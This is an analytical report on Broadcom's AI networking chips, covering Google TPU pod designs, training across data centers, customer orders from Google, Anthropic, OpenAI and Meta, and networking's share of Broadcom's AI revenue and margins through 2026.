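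Like Broadcom, Cisco uses deep buffers. Its P200 routing systems were shipping by October 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *Cisco Systems scales programmable AI network capacity with new silicon*). Cisco has long experience with the design. Its older Q200 chip combined 12.8 terabits per second with 8 gigabytes of HBM, enough to hold 5 milliseconds of data. Cisco is probably Broadcom's closer rival for buyers who want separate routers, while Nvidia's approach appeals to those who already own its switches and don't want to add another type of equipment.

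### Who uses Jericho

In the headline of its August 2025 release, Broadcom said that Jericho 4 was shipping, but customers were receiving only samples. Hasan Siraj, who heads software products at Broadcom, expected the chip to be in production equipment in the first quarter of 2026. Arista planned a router with HyperPort for the same quarter.

In June 2026, Tan said that Jericho 3 and Jericho 4 were behind "the world's largest deployments at multiple hyperscalers", according to MarketBeat. He didn't name the customers or say how much of this was Jericho 4.

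Meta uses Jericho 3 in routers that form an extra layer above the networks of individual buildings. Each router has up to 432 ports of 800 gigabits per second. Meta gives 16 to 48 petabits per second as an example of the capacity between two regions, which would take 20,000 to 60,000 links at 800 gigabits per second each. Each Jericho 3 has about 18 ports at that speed, so the long-distance side alone would need roughly 1,100 to 3,300 chips in each region.

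Meta typically oversubscribes the links that leave a building's network by 4.5 to 1. Applying that ratio to the earlier example of 131,072 accelerators gives an idea of what the scale-across network could add to Broadcom's sales. If each accelerator has an 800-gigabit connection, the routers need 23.3 petabits per second of capacity toward the buildings and, if both sides are equal, another 23.3 toward other sites. That takes about 1,820 Jericho 4 chips at 25.6 terabits per second each, compared with 3,072 Tomahawk 6 chips for a two-tier scale-out network. The operator would need fewer Jericho 4 chips if it provided less capacity between sites.

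### What training across sites costs in speed

Engineers can't send every kind of traffic over a long link. In the earlier example, tensor parallelism needs an all-reduce every 1.5 to 3 milliseconds, and 100 kilometers of fiber would add at least 1 millisecond to each. Data parallelism works better over long distances because the sites exchange gradients only once per training step. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, each of two sites would send 810 gigabytes per step, which takes about 2 seconds with one HyperPort and 20 milliseconds with 100.

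*CrossPipe* finds pipeline parallelism the most feasible method between data centers. The method's weakness is idle time, since each site has to wait for results from the previous one. *GeoPipe* (2025) reports a schedule that, on a network that loses no packets, cuts the share of idle time by 79% compared with a conventional schedule.

Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) measures what distance costs ordinary data parallelism. The researchers trained a model with 2 billion parameters and added accelerators at other locations for half of the computation. Total computation stayed the same, so the extra machines should have shortened the run:

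| Extra accelerators | Time with no communication cost | Ordinary data parallelism | Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.90 | 1.07 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 1.09 | 0.83 |
| 100% | 0.75 | 1.02 | 0.75 |
| 300% | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

With ordinary data parallelism, training took 19% to 36% longer than it would have if communication between machines took no time. Increasing the number of machines by less than 300% slowed training. Part of the delay came from copying the model to the new machines, and part from slow links without reserved bandwidth. A dedicated scale-across network would reduce both.

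Decoupled DiLoCo lost almost no time because the sites rarely wait for each other. Each site trains its own copy of the model. At every step it sends one twenty-fourth of the parameters to a central program, which combines the copies it has received and returns the result. The copies diverge slightly between exchanges, but in tests, models of up to 9 billion parameters performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. Google DeepMind (2026) also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

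Chinese and academic groups have tried related methods. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 418* that DiLoCoX can train a 107-billion-parameter model over 1-gigabit links 357 times as fast as with a plain all-reduce. In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026), three supercomputers trained a small model together and spent only 6% of their time on communication. But the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, was 34.7, against 28.2 for a model trained at one site. The sites exchanged updates only every 1,000 steps, which may explain part of the gap.

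Reinforcement learning is easier to divide, since one site can generate answers while another trains the model on them. The main traffic between the sites is then the updated model. In *TensorHub* (2026), accelerators at the second site waited 7.8 seconds for each update, and an extra copy of the model there let them keep working during the transfer.

These methods are a risk to Broadcom's scale-across sales. If the bandwidth Google DeepMind needed grew in proportion to model size, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 170 to 420 gigabits per second between sites, less than one 800-gigabit port provides. But the tests so far involve much smaller models, and Meta is building links between regions with tens of thousands of times that capacity. An operator with such a network can use conventional training methods and choose more freely where to run each job.

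## The customers' clusters: Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta

According to Statementdog, Barclays analyst Tom O'Malley said on Broadcom's September 2026 earnings call that he assumed customers who design an accelerator with Broadcom also choose its networking. Meta's first large order fits that assumption, but Google and Anthropic, the main buyers of Broadcom's XPUs so far, fit it less well because their TPUs can exchange data without a packet switch between them.

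### Inside an Ironwood pod

Ironwood is Google's seventh-generation TPU. Google groups up to 9,216 of these chips into a pod, its term for one scale-up network. According to Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, a full pod consists of 144 cubes of 64 chips, with four chips along each edge. Each chip links directly to six neighbors, one in each direction. The links wrap around to form a three-dimensional torus, so the last chip in a row also connects to the first. Data for a distant chip passes through the chips in between, which forward it in place of a switch.

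Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) describe how Google's TPUs are wired in *TPUv7*. Each cube of 64 TPUs fills one rack. Two of a chip's six links run across its circuit board. The other four use copper cable if they stay inside the cube and optical fiber if they leave it or wrap around to its opposite face. A cube has six faces with 16 chips on each, so it has 96 optical connections, or 1.5 transceivers per TPU.

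The fibers lead to optical circuit switches. Each switch serves one position on a pair of opposite faces, for all 144 cubes. A face has 16 positions and a cube has three pairs of faces, so a full pod needs 48 switches. Operators can use the switches to join any set of cubes into a group of the right shape for a job, and to leave out a failed cube. Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy (2025) report in *Ironwood* that all 9,216 chips can share 1.77 petabytes of memory this way.

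Each Ironwood can send 4.8 terabits per second over its six links. A full-bandwidth packet network with the same capacity would need two tiers and about 1,300 switch chips of the Tomahawk 6 class (3 × 9,216 × 4.8 / 102.4). The torus removes the need for those switch chips, but it isn't a full substitute because distant Ironwoods can't all exchange data at top speed.

Broadcom still earns money from the links through the SerDes in the TPUs, though that presumably counts as XPU revenue. A full pod also needs 13,824 transceivers, which could use Broadcom's signal processors and lasers, but Broadcom doesn't disclose how many do.

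### What changes with TPU 8i

In April 2026, Google announced two eighth-generation TPUs. TPU 8t is mainly for training models and TPU 8i for running them. TPU 8t keeps the torus, in pods of 9,600 chips. TPU 8i has a new layout called Boardfly, which *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) explains by counting network hops.

In a torus of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, the farthest chip is halfway around each ring, so data needs 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops to reach it. The distance matters little when chips mostly exchange data with their neighbors, as in much of training, but it is a bigger problem for the all-to-all exchanges of mixture-of-experts models.

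Boardfly has three levels:

1. Four chips on a board form a ring.
2. Copper cables connect eight boards directly to one another, which makes a group of 32 chips.
3. Optical circuit switches join up to 36 groups into a pod of 1,152 chips, of which up to 1,024 are active.

The longest path is seven hops. Google says the change cuts latency by up to 50% for work that involves a lot of communication.

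Each board has 16 outside connections and uses 11 of them within its group. The other five on each board give the group 40 optical connections to the other 35 groups, or 1.25 per chip, slightly fewer than in an Ironwood pod. TPU 8i therefore gives Broadcom no new opportunity to sell packet switches inside the pod, although it is the TPU that Broadcom helped design.

### The network between the pods

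Packet switches play a larger part outside the pod. Google Cloud's current design has three networks: one inside each pod, one that connects accelerators in different pods, and an older network called Jupiter for storage and general computing. Jupiter also connects separate sites for very large training runs.

Each Ironwood chip has only 100 gigabits per second of bandwidth to the network outside its pod, about one forty-eighth of its bandwidth inside the pod. Patel and colleagues estimate that the outside network can join 16 pods, or 147,456 TPUs. They also say it has optical circuit switches at the top, in place of a tier of packet switches.

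Google built a new network called Virgo for TPU 8t, with up to four times Ironwood's bandwidth per chip. *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) describes two tiers of packet switches with many ports each, divided into several planes. OpenAI and Microsoft use the same approach. Virgo can connect 134,000 TPUs at full bandwidth. At 400 gigabits per second per TPU, this requires about 1,570 Tomahawk 6-class switch chips, compared with about 390 at Ironwood's speed.

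Google doesn't name the supplier of the switch chips in its description of Virgo. The network's size is close to 131,072 endpoints, the most that two tiers of 512-port switches can connect on one plane. Tomahawk 6 would suit such a design, but so would a rival chip with as many ports. Kawwas's statement that nearly all of Broadcom's hyperscale XPU customers have deployed Tomahawk 6 is better evidence that Google uses the chip, since it probably covers Google, but it doesn't establish whether Google uses it in Virgo or elsewhere.

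### The April 2026 agreements with Google

Broadcom disclosed two agreements with Google in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in April 2026. Under the first, Broadcom will develop and supply future generations of TPUs. The second is a "Supply Assurance Agreement" for networking and other components in Google's next-generation AI racks, which could run through 2031.

A separate networking agreement could matter as Google adds other chip designers, because Google could buy Broadcom's network parts for racks that contain another designer's TPUs. The description is broad, though, and could cover switch chips, optical parts or both.

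The companies did not disclose financial terms, according to Reuters' *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google’s custom AI chips* (2026). In September, Tan said Broadcom planned to deliver TPUs worth tens of billions of dollars a year to Google over the next several years, but he gave no figure for networking.

### Anthropic: more TPUs, few extra switches

Anthropic uses the same TPUs as Google, so its pods don't need packet switches either. Patel and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's first big deal covered a million Ironwood TPUs, and that it would rent 600,000 from Google's cloud business and buy the other 400,000 from Broadcom in finished racks for about $10 billion. By June 2026, Tan was telling analysts that Broadcom sold only chips, not racks, according to MarketBeat.

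Tan expects Anthropic to deploy 1 gigawatt of Ironwoods in 2026, 5 gigawatts of TPU 8i in 2027 and another 10 gigawatts in 2028. Broadcom was more cautious in its April filing, which put the capacity starting in 2027 at about 3.5 gigawatts and made it contingent on Anthropic's success.

On Tan's figures, Anthropic will become Broadcom's largest XPU customer in 2027. Its growth should raise accelerator revenue much faster than switch revenue, which would reduce networking's share of AI revenue. A similar shift may already have happened in the quarter that ended on August 2, when Broadcom delivered large numbers of Ironwoods to Google and Anthropic and XPUs rose to 73% of AI revenue.

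### OpenAI and Meta: orders that include the network

OpenAI's first custom accelerator, Jalapeño, began shipping in the same quarter. OpenAI is contractually committed to deploying 1.3 gigawatts in 2027, as part of a 2025 agreement for 10 gigawatts by 2029. Tan expects more than 5 gigawatts in 2028, split between Jalapeño and its successor.

The 2025 agreement provides for racks connected by Broadcom's Ethernet products. If Jalapeño uses them in its scale-up network as well as between racks, each accelerator will bring Broadcom far more switch revenue than a TPU does. In June and September, Tan gave the size of the 2027 deployment but did not say how much of its value was networking.

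In June he said that Broadcom had received Meta's first order for 1 gigawatt, which "includes XPUs and our networking", and would start delivering it in the second half of 2027. Broadcom expects to supply 3 gigawatts of Meta's accelerators, called MTIA, through 2028. Production shipments of an MTIA chip for recommendations and running models were due to begin earlier, in the quarter that ended around the start of November 2026.

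Meta's order for its first gigawatt could contain roughly $3 billion to $12 billion of networking, if networking's share of the order is similar to its share of Broadcom's AI revenue in the first three quarters of fiscal 2026, which was between 27% and about 40%. The range is wide partly because estimates of Broadcom's sales per gigawatt differ. Tan said in September that Broadcom sells $20 billion to $30 billion of products per gigawatt. On the same call, Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon had calculated only $11 billion to $12 billion from the company's forecasts. Part of that gap may come from timing, because Tan does not expect every planned gigawatt to enter service within the forecast period.

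Broadcom's other two XPU customers had placed orders worth $6 billion by June, with shipments due to start in late 2026. Tan did not name them or describe their networks.

### Customers who buy GPUs

A company that runs only GPUs doesn't need an XPU, so network chips are the main thing Broadcom can sell it. Broadcom can also sell network chips to some XPU customers, such as Meta, for the large GPU clusters they still run.

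Smaller cloud companies may be harder for Broadcom to win. Patel and colleagues argue that those Nvidia has invested in, such as CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda, have a strong incentive to avoid competing technology, including Arista's switches, many of which contain Broadcom chips. Lambda's choice of Nvidia switches for its cluster in Quebec fits the argument, though Nvidia's co-packaged optics could explain the choice on their own.

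The table estimates how many Tomahawk 6-class switch chips Broadcom could sell for 100,000 accelerators of each type. It assumes two full-bandwidth tiers between pods or racks. For an Ethernet scale-up network, it uses the bandwidth of Nvidia's GB200, 7.2 terabits per second.

| Accelerators | Scale-up network | Scale-out bandwidth for each | Switch chips per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood | Direct links | 100 gigabits per second | 290 |
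| TPU 8t | Direct links | 400 gigabits per second | 1,170 |
| Nvidia GPUs | Nvidia's own switches | 800 gigabits per second | 2,340 |
| XPUs or GPUs with Ethernet scale-up | Ethernet switches | 800 gigabits per second | 9,380 |

These figures are maximums, since the buyer could choose another supplier or provide less bandwidth. The Ironwood figure is especially rough because Google's network doesn't follow the two-tier design. But the differences are large enough to remain after such corrections. A GPU owner who buys no XPUs could need twice as many Broadcom switch chips as a buyer of the same number of TPU 8t chips. A buyer of XPUs with an Ethernet scale-up network could need eight times as many.

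The number of accelerators Broadcom sells is therefore a poor guide to its switch sales. Switch sales should grow faster than XPU shipments if OpenAI and Meta take a larger share of those shipments, and more slowly if Anthropic's TPUs account for most of the growth.

### Dependence on six customers

Tan said in September that four of Broadcom's six XPU customers were "just simply going to be huge". Rasgon counts about 20 gigawatts in Broadcom's customers' plans for 2028, including about 15 from Anthropic and OpenAI.

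Those two also need outside money to pay for their equipment. Broadcom has set up a financing platform with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to fund more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028. The first $35 billion pays for 1 gigawatt for Anthropic. Broadcom may guarantee part of the equipment's later value, and Jack Adair of the research firm Melius put its maximum exposure on the first $35 billion at about $29 billion. Broadcom's chief financial officer, Amie Thuener, considers the risk low because the AI companies are growing more profitable and the equipment should keep its value. But if one of these companies ran into trouble, Broadcom could both lose future orders and owe money on equipment it had already sold.

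The risk may have eased somewhat since then. Tan expected a stock market listing to improve Anthropic's credit, and the company went public in November.

Network chips carry less of this risk than XPUs. Broadcom can offer a standard Tomahawk switch chip to another buyer, including a GPU owner, while an accelerator built for one customer's models has few other uses. But if a customer canceled a data center, networking sales would fall too.

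### MediaTek and Marvell at Google

Broadcom was Google's only design partner for TPUs from 2015 until the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek joined the program in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. MediaTek works on TPU 8t and Broadcom on TPU 8i.

One reason is cost. According to Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments in 2028* (2026), Broadcom's full-service arrangement includes a 15% to 20% markup, which Google avoids by dividing the work differently with MediaTek. Counterpoint expects MediaTek to supply 26% of custom AI server chips by 2028, or nearly 5 million units. Supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo reported that Google has also chosen MediaTek for an upgraded version of its ninth-generation TPU, according to Asianet Newsable.

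In August 2026, Marvell reached its own agreement to develop custom AI chips for Google. Broadcom's shares fell 3.9% that afternoon, according to StockStory's *Why Broadcom (AVGO) Stock Is Trading Lower Today* (2026). Marvell is a particular concern for Broadcom because it also sells networking chips, so it could offer Google both the custom chips and the networking chips that Broadcom sells now.

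Tan acknowledged in June that he expected Google to use several suppliers. The bank Macquarie took this as an admission that Broadcom was losing some of its TPU business, according to TechNews' *博通坦言 TPU 丟單，客戶 Google 朝供應商多元化發展* (2026). A month later, Morgan Stanley said fears that MediaTek would take TPU business were overdone and still saw Broadcom as a core beneficiary of AI spending, according to TechNews' *博通從史高摔 2 成 大摩：聯發科搶食 TPU 疑慮過頭* (2026).

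In September, Tan pointed out that Broadcom was already shipping TPU 8i while MediaTek had not yet shipped TPU 8t, although work on 8t had started earlier. That is a good argument that Broadcom is skilled at finishing difficult chips on time, but Google still has reasons to want more than one supplier.

### The reported cut in TPU 8i orders

In early December 2026, reports circulated that Google had cut its 2027 orders for TPU 8i. Kuo, of TF International Securities, had described such a cut on November 20. According to 东方财富网's *郭明錤：谷歌预计将调整TPU 8t与8i系列2027年出货比重* (2026), his industry survey found that Google had lowered its 2027 plans by about 1 million chips, mostly the more expensive 8i Max. That is about 20% of the year's TPU 8i shipments, which implies a total of around 5 million.

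Kuo also expected Google to take more of MediaTek's TPU 8t, though the details were not settled. He linked the change to tight supplies and Google's policy of giving computing power first to developing its leading models. By his account, Google wants more chips for training and is not necessarily dissatisfied with TPU 8i.

Kuo's figures are an outside analyst's estimates, and neither Broadcom nor Google appears to have confirmed them. Broadcom's next scheduled chance to comment is its December 9 earnings call.

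If Kuo is right, most of the damage to Broadcom would be in accelerators. Anthropic's finished racks cost about $25,000 per TPU, and at that price a million chips would be worth $25 billion. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because Broadcom now sells the chips without the racks and the 8i Max is probably priced differently from Ironwood.

The effect on network chips would be much smaller. Broadcom would lose no switch sales inside the pods, because they don't use packet switches, but there would be up to 1.25 million fewer optical connections. A million TPUs would need about 2,900 switch chips between the pods at Ironwood's bandwidth, or 11,700 at TPU 8t's.

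Broadcom might even recover those switch sales. If Google replaced the million TPU 8i chips with as many TPU 8t chips, the new chips would need up to 11,700 switch chips. MediaTek's role in designing the TPUs would not change that number. Networking's share of Broadcom's AI revenue would then rise because accelerator sales had fallen.

Broadcom could also offer the freed manufacturing capacity to other customers. Tan said in September that demand for 2027 exceeded the supply Broadcom had secured. If the capacity went to OpenAI or Meta, and their accelerators use Ethernet inside the rack, Broadcom would sell more switch chips than it would have under Google's original order. Reallocating the capacity takes time because each customer's XPU is a different chip and the data centers have to be ready for it.

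## How the networking forecast has held up since March 2026

In March, Hock Tan forecast that networking would make up 40% of AI revenue in the following quarter and between 33% and 40% after that. The first forecast was nearly exact. One quarter later, from May to July 2026, networking's share fell below the range to 27%, even though its revenue reached a new high of about $4.5 billion.

The table compares the March forecast with the results, in billions of dollars. The last two columns are AI revenue multiplied by the share Tan gave for each quarter.

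| Quarter | AI revenue | March forecast of networking's share | Actual share | Networking (derived) | Accelerators (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 to January 2025 | 4.1 (derived) | – | about 40% | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| February to April 2025 | 4.4 | – | 40% | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| May to July 2025 | 5.2 | – | 35% | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| August to October 2025 | 6.5 | – | – | – | – |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 8.4 | – | about 33% | 2.8 | 5.6 |
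| February to April 2026 | 10.8 | 40% | almost 40% | at most 4.3 | at least 6.5 |
| May to July 2026 | 16.7 | 33% to 40% | 27% | 4.5 | 12.2 |
| August to October 2026 | 21.7 (company forecast) | 33% to 40% | due December 9 | – | – |

The $16.7 billion comes from Broadcom's September 2 results (Broadcom, 2026). Tan gave only the accelerators' share for that quarter, 73%, so networking's share is the remaining 27%, or about $4.5 billion. His growth figure supports this. According to Statementdog, he said networking revenue was more than 2.5 times that of a year earlier, and 2.5 times the year-earlier $1.8 billion is $4.5 billion.

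In the first three quarters of fiscal 2026, networking made up 32% of AI revenue, just below the bottom of Tan's range. It brought in about $11.6 billion, more than twice the $5.2 billion of the same period a year earlier.

### Why the share fell while sales grew

Accelerator revenue rose by almost 90% in three months, from about $6.5 billion to $12.2 billion. Networking revenue rose by between $0.2 billion and $0.4 billion, depending on how close "almost 40%" was to 40%.

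Tan had announced part of this jump a year in advance. In September 2025 he said that a new customer had ordered more than $10 billion of racks with XPUs, and that the whole order would probably be delivered in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, according to AllMind's *Q3 2025 Broadcom Inc Earnings Call*. The customer was Anthropic, which then ordered another $11 billion for late 2026, according to AllMind's *Q4 2025 Broadcom Inc Earnings Call*. Broadcom has since stopped selling whole racks, so the first order may have brought in less than $10 billion. But large numbers of Ironwoods went to Anthropic and Google on schedule, and a forecast range that started at 33% made little allowance for a delivery of that size.

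These accelerators also need few packet switches. From one quarter to the next, networking revenue grew by less than 10 cents for each extra dollar of accelerator revenue. In the February to April quarter, Broadcom had sold about 66 cents of networking for every dollar of accelerators.

Timing probably explains some of the difference. In December 2025, according to AllMind, Tan said customers were building their data center infrastructure before installing accelerators. Some of the networking equipment for the summer's accelerators may therefore have shipped in the spring, which would have raised networking's share in one quarter and lowered it in the next. Its share for the two quarters combined was 32%. The gap between networking and accelerator shipments can't be very long, though. Six months earlier, Tan had said networking goes "pretty hand in hand" with accelerators, according to MarketBeat's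 *Broadcom Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*.

Large swings are also normal in this business. In the February to April quarter of 2025, networking grew by more than 170% from a year earlier, while accelerators grew by a double-digit percentage. In the summer of 2026, accelerators grew much faster than networking.

### Tan's warning in June

By June, Tan had lowered his expectations. On that month's call, Goldman Sachs analyst Jim Schneider asked whether networking would stay near the top of the range. Tan called 40% a case where "stars align," with Broadcom selling a lot of networking to owners of clusters without XPUs while its sales to XPU customers also grew. He thought the share would probably go no higher and expected it to be "closer to around 30%," according to MarketBeat.

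He presented the 30% figure as something he had said before, but it was outside the range he had given three months earlier, in March. It also turned out slightly too high for the next quarter. Broadcom was then forecasting AI revenue of $16 billion, and 30% of that would have been $4.8 billion, about $0.3 billion more than networking brought in.

Tan's forecasts of networking's share have missed in the other direction too, as when it stayed at 40% in early 2025. His forecasts of total AI revenue have been much more accurate, though each was a little low: $8.2 billion against an actual $8.4 billion, then $10.7 billion against $10.8 billion, then $16 billion against $16.7 billion. Broadcom seems to find it easier to predict how much it will ship in a quarter than which products will make up the total.

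### What Broadcom forecast in September

For the August to October quarter, Tan expected both XPU and networking revenue to triple from a year earlier, which would be a sharp recovery for networking. Networking brought in about $2.2 billion a year earlier if its share of AI revenue was between 33% and 35%, as in the quarters before and after. Exactly tripling that would give at least $6.5 billion. If networking grew as fast as total AI revenue, which Broadcom expects to be 3.3 times as high, it could bring in up to $7.6 billion.

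Networking would then make up 30% to 35% of AI revenue, close to or inside the March range. Its revenue would rise by at least 44% in three months, while accelerator revenue would rise by no more than 25%. Networking revenue below about $6 billion in the December 9 results would be hard to reconcile with what Tan said in September.

Broadcom also raised its forecast of AI revenue for fiscal 2026 from $56 billion to $58 billion. If the fourth quarter goes as forecast, networking would account for $18 billion to $19 billion of that, or 31% to 33%. In fiscal 2025, networking brought in roughly $7.5 billion.

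For the following years, Tan forecast AI revenue of about $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and $230 billion in fiscal 2028. He gave no figure for networking but expected it to grow "just as fast as XPUs over the next few years". The table shows what networking would bring in at four possible shares:

| Networking's share of AI revenue | Fiscal 2027 | Fiscal 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 27%, as in May to July 2026 | $31 billion | $62 billion |
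| 30%, Tan's figure from June | $35 billion | $69 billion |
| 33%, the bottom of the March range | $38 billion | $76 billion |
| 40%, the top of the March range | $46 billion | $92 billion |

If networking grows as fast as XPUs, its share stays constant, so the estimate for fiscal 2027 depends on the starting period. Networking would bring in $36 billion to $38 billion that year if the starting period is all of fiscal 2026, or $31 billion if it is the May to July quarter. Tan didn't say which he meant.

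Networking could still bring in the $33 billion or more that the March forecasts implied for 2027. A 29% share of $115 billion in AI revenue would be enough.

### Can networking keep up with accelerators?

The customers' plans make this difficult in 2027 because about half of the roughly 10 gigawatts Broadcom expects to supply will go to Anthropic, whose pods contain no packet switches. The mix should improve in 2028, when Anthropic would still take about half of the roughly 20 gigawatts planned but OpenAI's share would rise from 13% to about a quarter. If OpenAI uses Broadcom's Ethernet chips inside its racks as well as between them, networking could grow faster than accelerators that year.

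Even customers whose accelerators use Ethernet may buy their switches from another company. AllMind reported that Tan acknowledged this in September 2025, saying that the XPUs have Ethernet interfaces and that the switches "need not be" Broadcom's.

Sales to GPU owners, which helped produce the high share in the spring, are therefore important to the forecast. Broadcom doesn't disclose their size. If they stay level while XPU revenue doubles, networking will probably fall behind, unless XPU customers start to buy more networking equipment per accelerator. Google's reported cut in TPU 8i orders would raise networking's share, but only by reducing accelerator revenue.

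### How much the mix matters for profit

Kirsten Spears said in June that networking has a higher gross margin than XPUs and some wireless chips. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the products. Amie Thuener, who succeeded Spears as chief financial officer, said in September that one reason for the difference is the growing amount of memory in XPUs. Broadcom presumably buys that memory from other companies and earns a lower margin on it than on its own designs.

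The gross margin of the semiconductor segment fits this account. It was 69% and 70% in two quarters when networking made up about 40% of AI revenue, and 67% in the quarters when the share was 35% and 27%. (Thuener first gave the latest figure as 76% and corrected it later in the call. Broadcom's published totals also work out to 67%.)

Broadcom doesn't publish margins for XPUs or networking, but the last two quarters allow a rough estimate:

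1. After subtracting software, gross profit from chips was about $10.4 billion in the February to April quarter and $14.0 billion in the next.
2. Chip revenue rose by about $5.8 billion between those quarters. Nearly all of the increase came from accelerators, because non-AI chips stayed at $4.2 billion and networking rose only slightly.
3. The extra revenue therefore earned a gross margin of about 60%, which is a reasonable estimate for XPUs.
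4. At 60%, XPUs would have earned $7.3 billion in the May to July quarter. The other chips would have earned the remaining $6.6 billion or so on revenue of $8.6 billion, a margin of about 77%.

The 77% margin covers both networking and non-AI chips. Some wireless chips have low margins, so the margin on networking alone is probably higher. The estimate assumes each product's margin stayed the same from one quarter to the next, and rounding in the published figures could move the 60% by two or three points.

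On these numbers, the mix of networking and XPU revenue matters less than the attention it gets suggests. A networking share of 40% instead of 27% in fiscal 2027 would move about $15 billion of revenue from XPUs to networking and raise gross profit by about $2.5 billion, from roughly $74 billion to $77 billion. Selling $4 billion more of XPUs would have about the same effect on gross profit.

Tan would rather investors look at operating margin, which also accounts for research, sales and administrative expenses. He argues that revenue grows much faster than these expenses. The semiconductor segment spent $1.2 billion on them in each of the last two quarters, while their share of its revenue fell from 8% to 6%.

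Keeping expenses low has worked well so far, but there isn't much left to gain. Expenses are 6% of the segment's revenue, so cutting them to zero would add only six points to its operating margin. That margin already slipped from 62% to 61% between the two quarters as gross margin fell. Broadcom forecast a company-wide operating margin of 66% for the August to October quarter, down from 67.9%. If XPUs with more memory keep growing faster than everything else, lower expenses can't fully offset the fall in gross margin.

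The company's gross margin fell from 77.1% to 75% this summer, mostly because the margin on chips fell. Spears had attributed the expected drop to the mix of chips and software, and said it wasn't a structural change in chip margins. Software did shrink as a share of revenue.

### Wafers, substrates, memory and lasers

Tan said in September that Broadcom had secured enough supply for its fiscal 2027 and 2028 forecasts. In June he had said the company was still working on supply for 2028, so it apparently made progress over the summer. Broadcom has not published the contracts, so these statements are its own account.

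Tan named advanced silicon wafers, substrates and high-bandwidth memory as the three main limits. Broadcom's substrate factory in Singapore is due to start production in fiscal 2027 and should relieve what he called a key part of the bottleneck. Customers must also find ordinary memory for their servers, which Broadcom doesn't necessarily supply.

Broadcom's balance sheet suggests that supply was tight over the summer. Between early May and early August, its inventory grew by about 4%, while the quarterly cost of the products it sold rose by 44%. Inventory therefore fell from about 11 weeks of sales to about eight. Broadcom may instead have built up stock in the spring for deliveries it had already planned. Spears said in June that inventory had risen in anticipation of faster growth in the second half.

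Each shortage would affect networking's share differently. XPUs need high-bandwidth memory and Tomahawk switch chips don't, so a memory shortage would reduce accelerator sales and raise networking's share. A laser shortage would lower it by holding back sales of lasers and optical signal processors. Both businesses need wafers and substrates. If Broadcom had to ration them, networking's higher margins would be a reason to favor it, but the company also has large commitments to its XPU customers.

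### Power and buildings

"We can ship significantly more," Tan said in September, but he questioned whether customers would install the chips on time, according to CRN. Customers also need what the industry calls "land, power and shell", the shell being the data center building. Tan said that when new capacity can start operating depends on these, and that Broadcom checks each customer's sites before including an order in its forecast.

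Customers order so early partly because construction takes a long time. In the February to April quarter, Broadcom took more than $30 billion of AI orders and shipped $10.8 billion. Tan attributed this partly to customers arranging power and buildings along with their chips. These orders show strong demand, but many depend on construction projects that could run late.

It is hard to tell how much delay the forecast already allows for. Broadcom's customers plan about 30 gigawatts across fiscal 2027 and 2028, and Tan said he expected somewhat less to enter service by then. The revenue forecasts for those two years total $345 billion. At the $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt that Tan gave on the same call, that revenue corresponds to only 12 to 17 gigawatts, about half of the plan.

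Either Tan's forecast is very cautious or Broadcom earns less per gigawatt than he said. In June, TD Cowen analyst Joshua Buchalter quoted an earlier company figure of $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, MarketBeat reported. At that rate the forecast would cover 17 to 23 gigawatts, which fits better with "somewhat less" than 30. If the forecast is very cautious, revenue could end up well above it as long as construction goes smoothly, but if Broadcom earns less per gigawatt, the forecast leaves less room for delays.

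A construction delay would usually push revenue into a later quarter rather than eliminate it. The effect on networking's share would depend on when the delay occurred. If the customer had already installed the network, Broadcom would have booked those sales, and only accelerator sales would be delayed.

### Money for the AI labs

Anthropic and OpenAI, which need outside financing, account for about 21 of the 30 gigawatts. Tan said Broadcom's other four XPU customers can pay for their own equipment.

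If every gigawatt cost $35 billion, like the first, the 20 gigawatts planned under Broadcom's financing platform would require $700 billion by the end of 2028. Tan defends the lending by arguing that a lab can earn about $30 billion a year from each gigawatt. Even if he is right, the lab has to pay for electricity, staff and research out of that money and find enough customers for all the new capacity at once.

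Thuener said that the labs would look for money from many sources and that Broadcom would decide case by case whether to help. The platform is therefore unlikely to finance everything in the forecast. If lenders became more cautious, Broadcom would have to take on more of the risk itself or ship fewer chips.

Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya also noted that the labs often run their models in data centers owned by cloud companies, which may prefer other accelerators and in some cases have ties to Nvidia. Tan agreed that the labs use such data centers for now but said they want to run their own as soon as they can. Broadcom might still sell switches to a cloud company that chose GPUs, unless that company was close to Nvidia.
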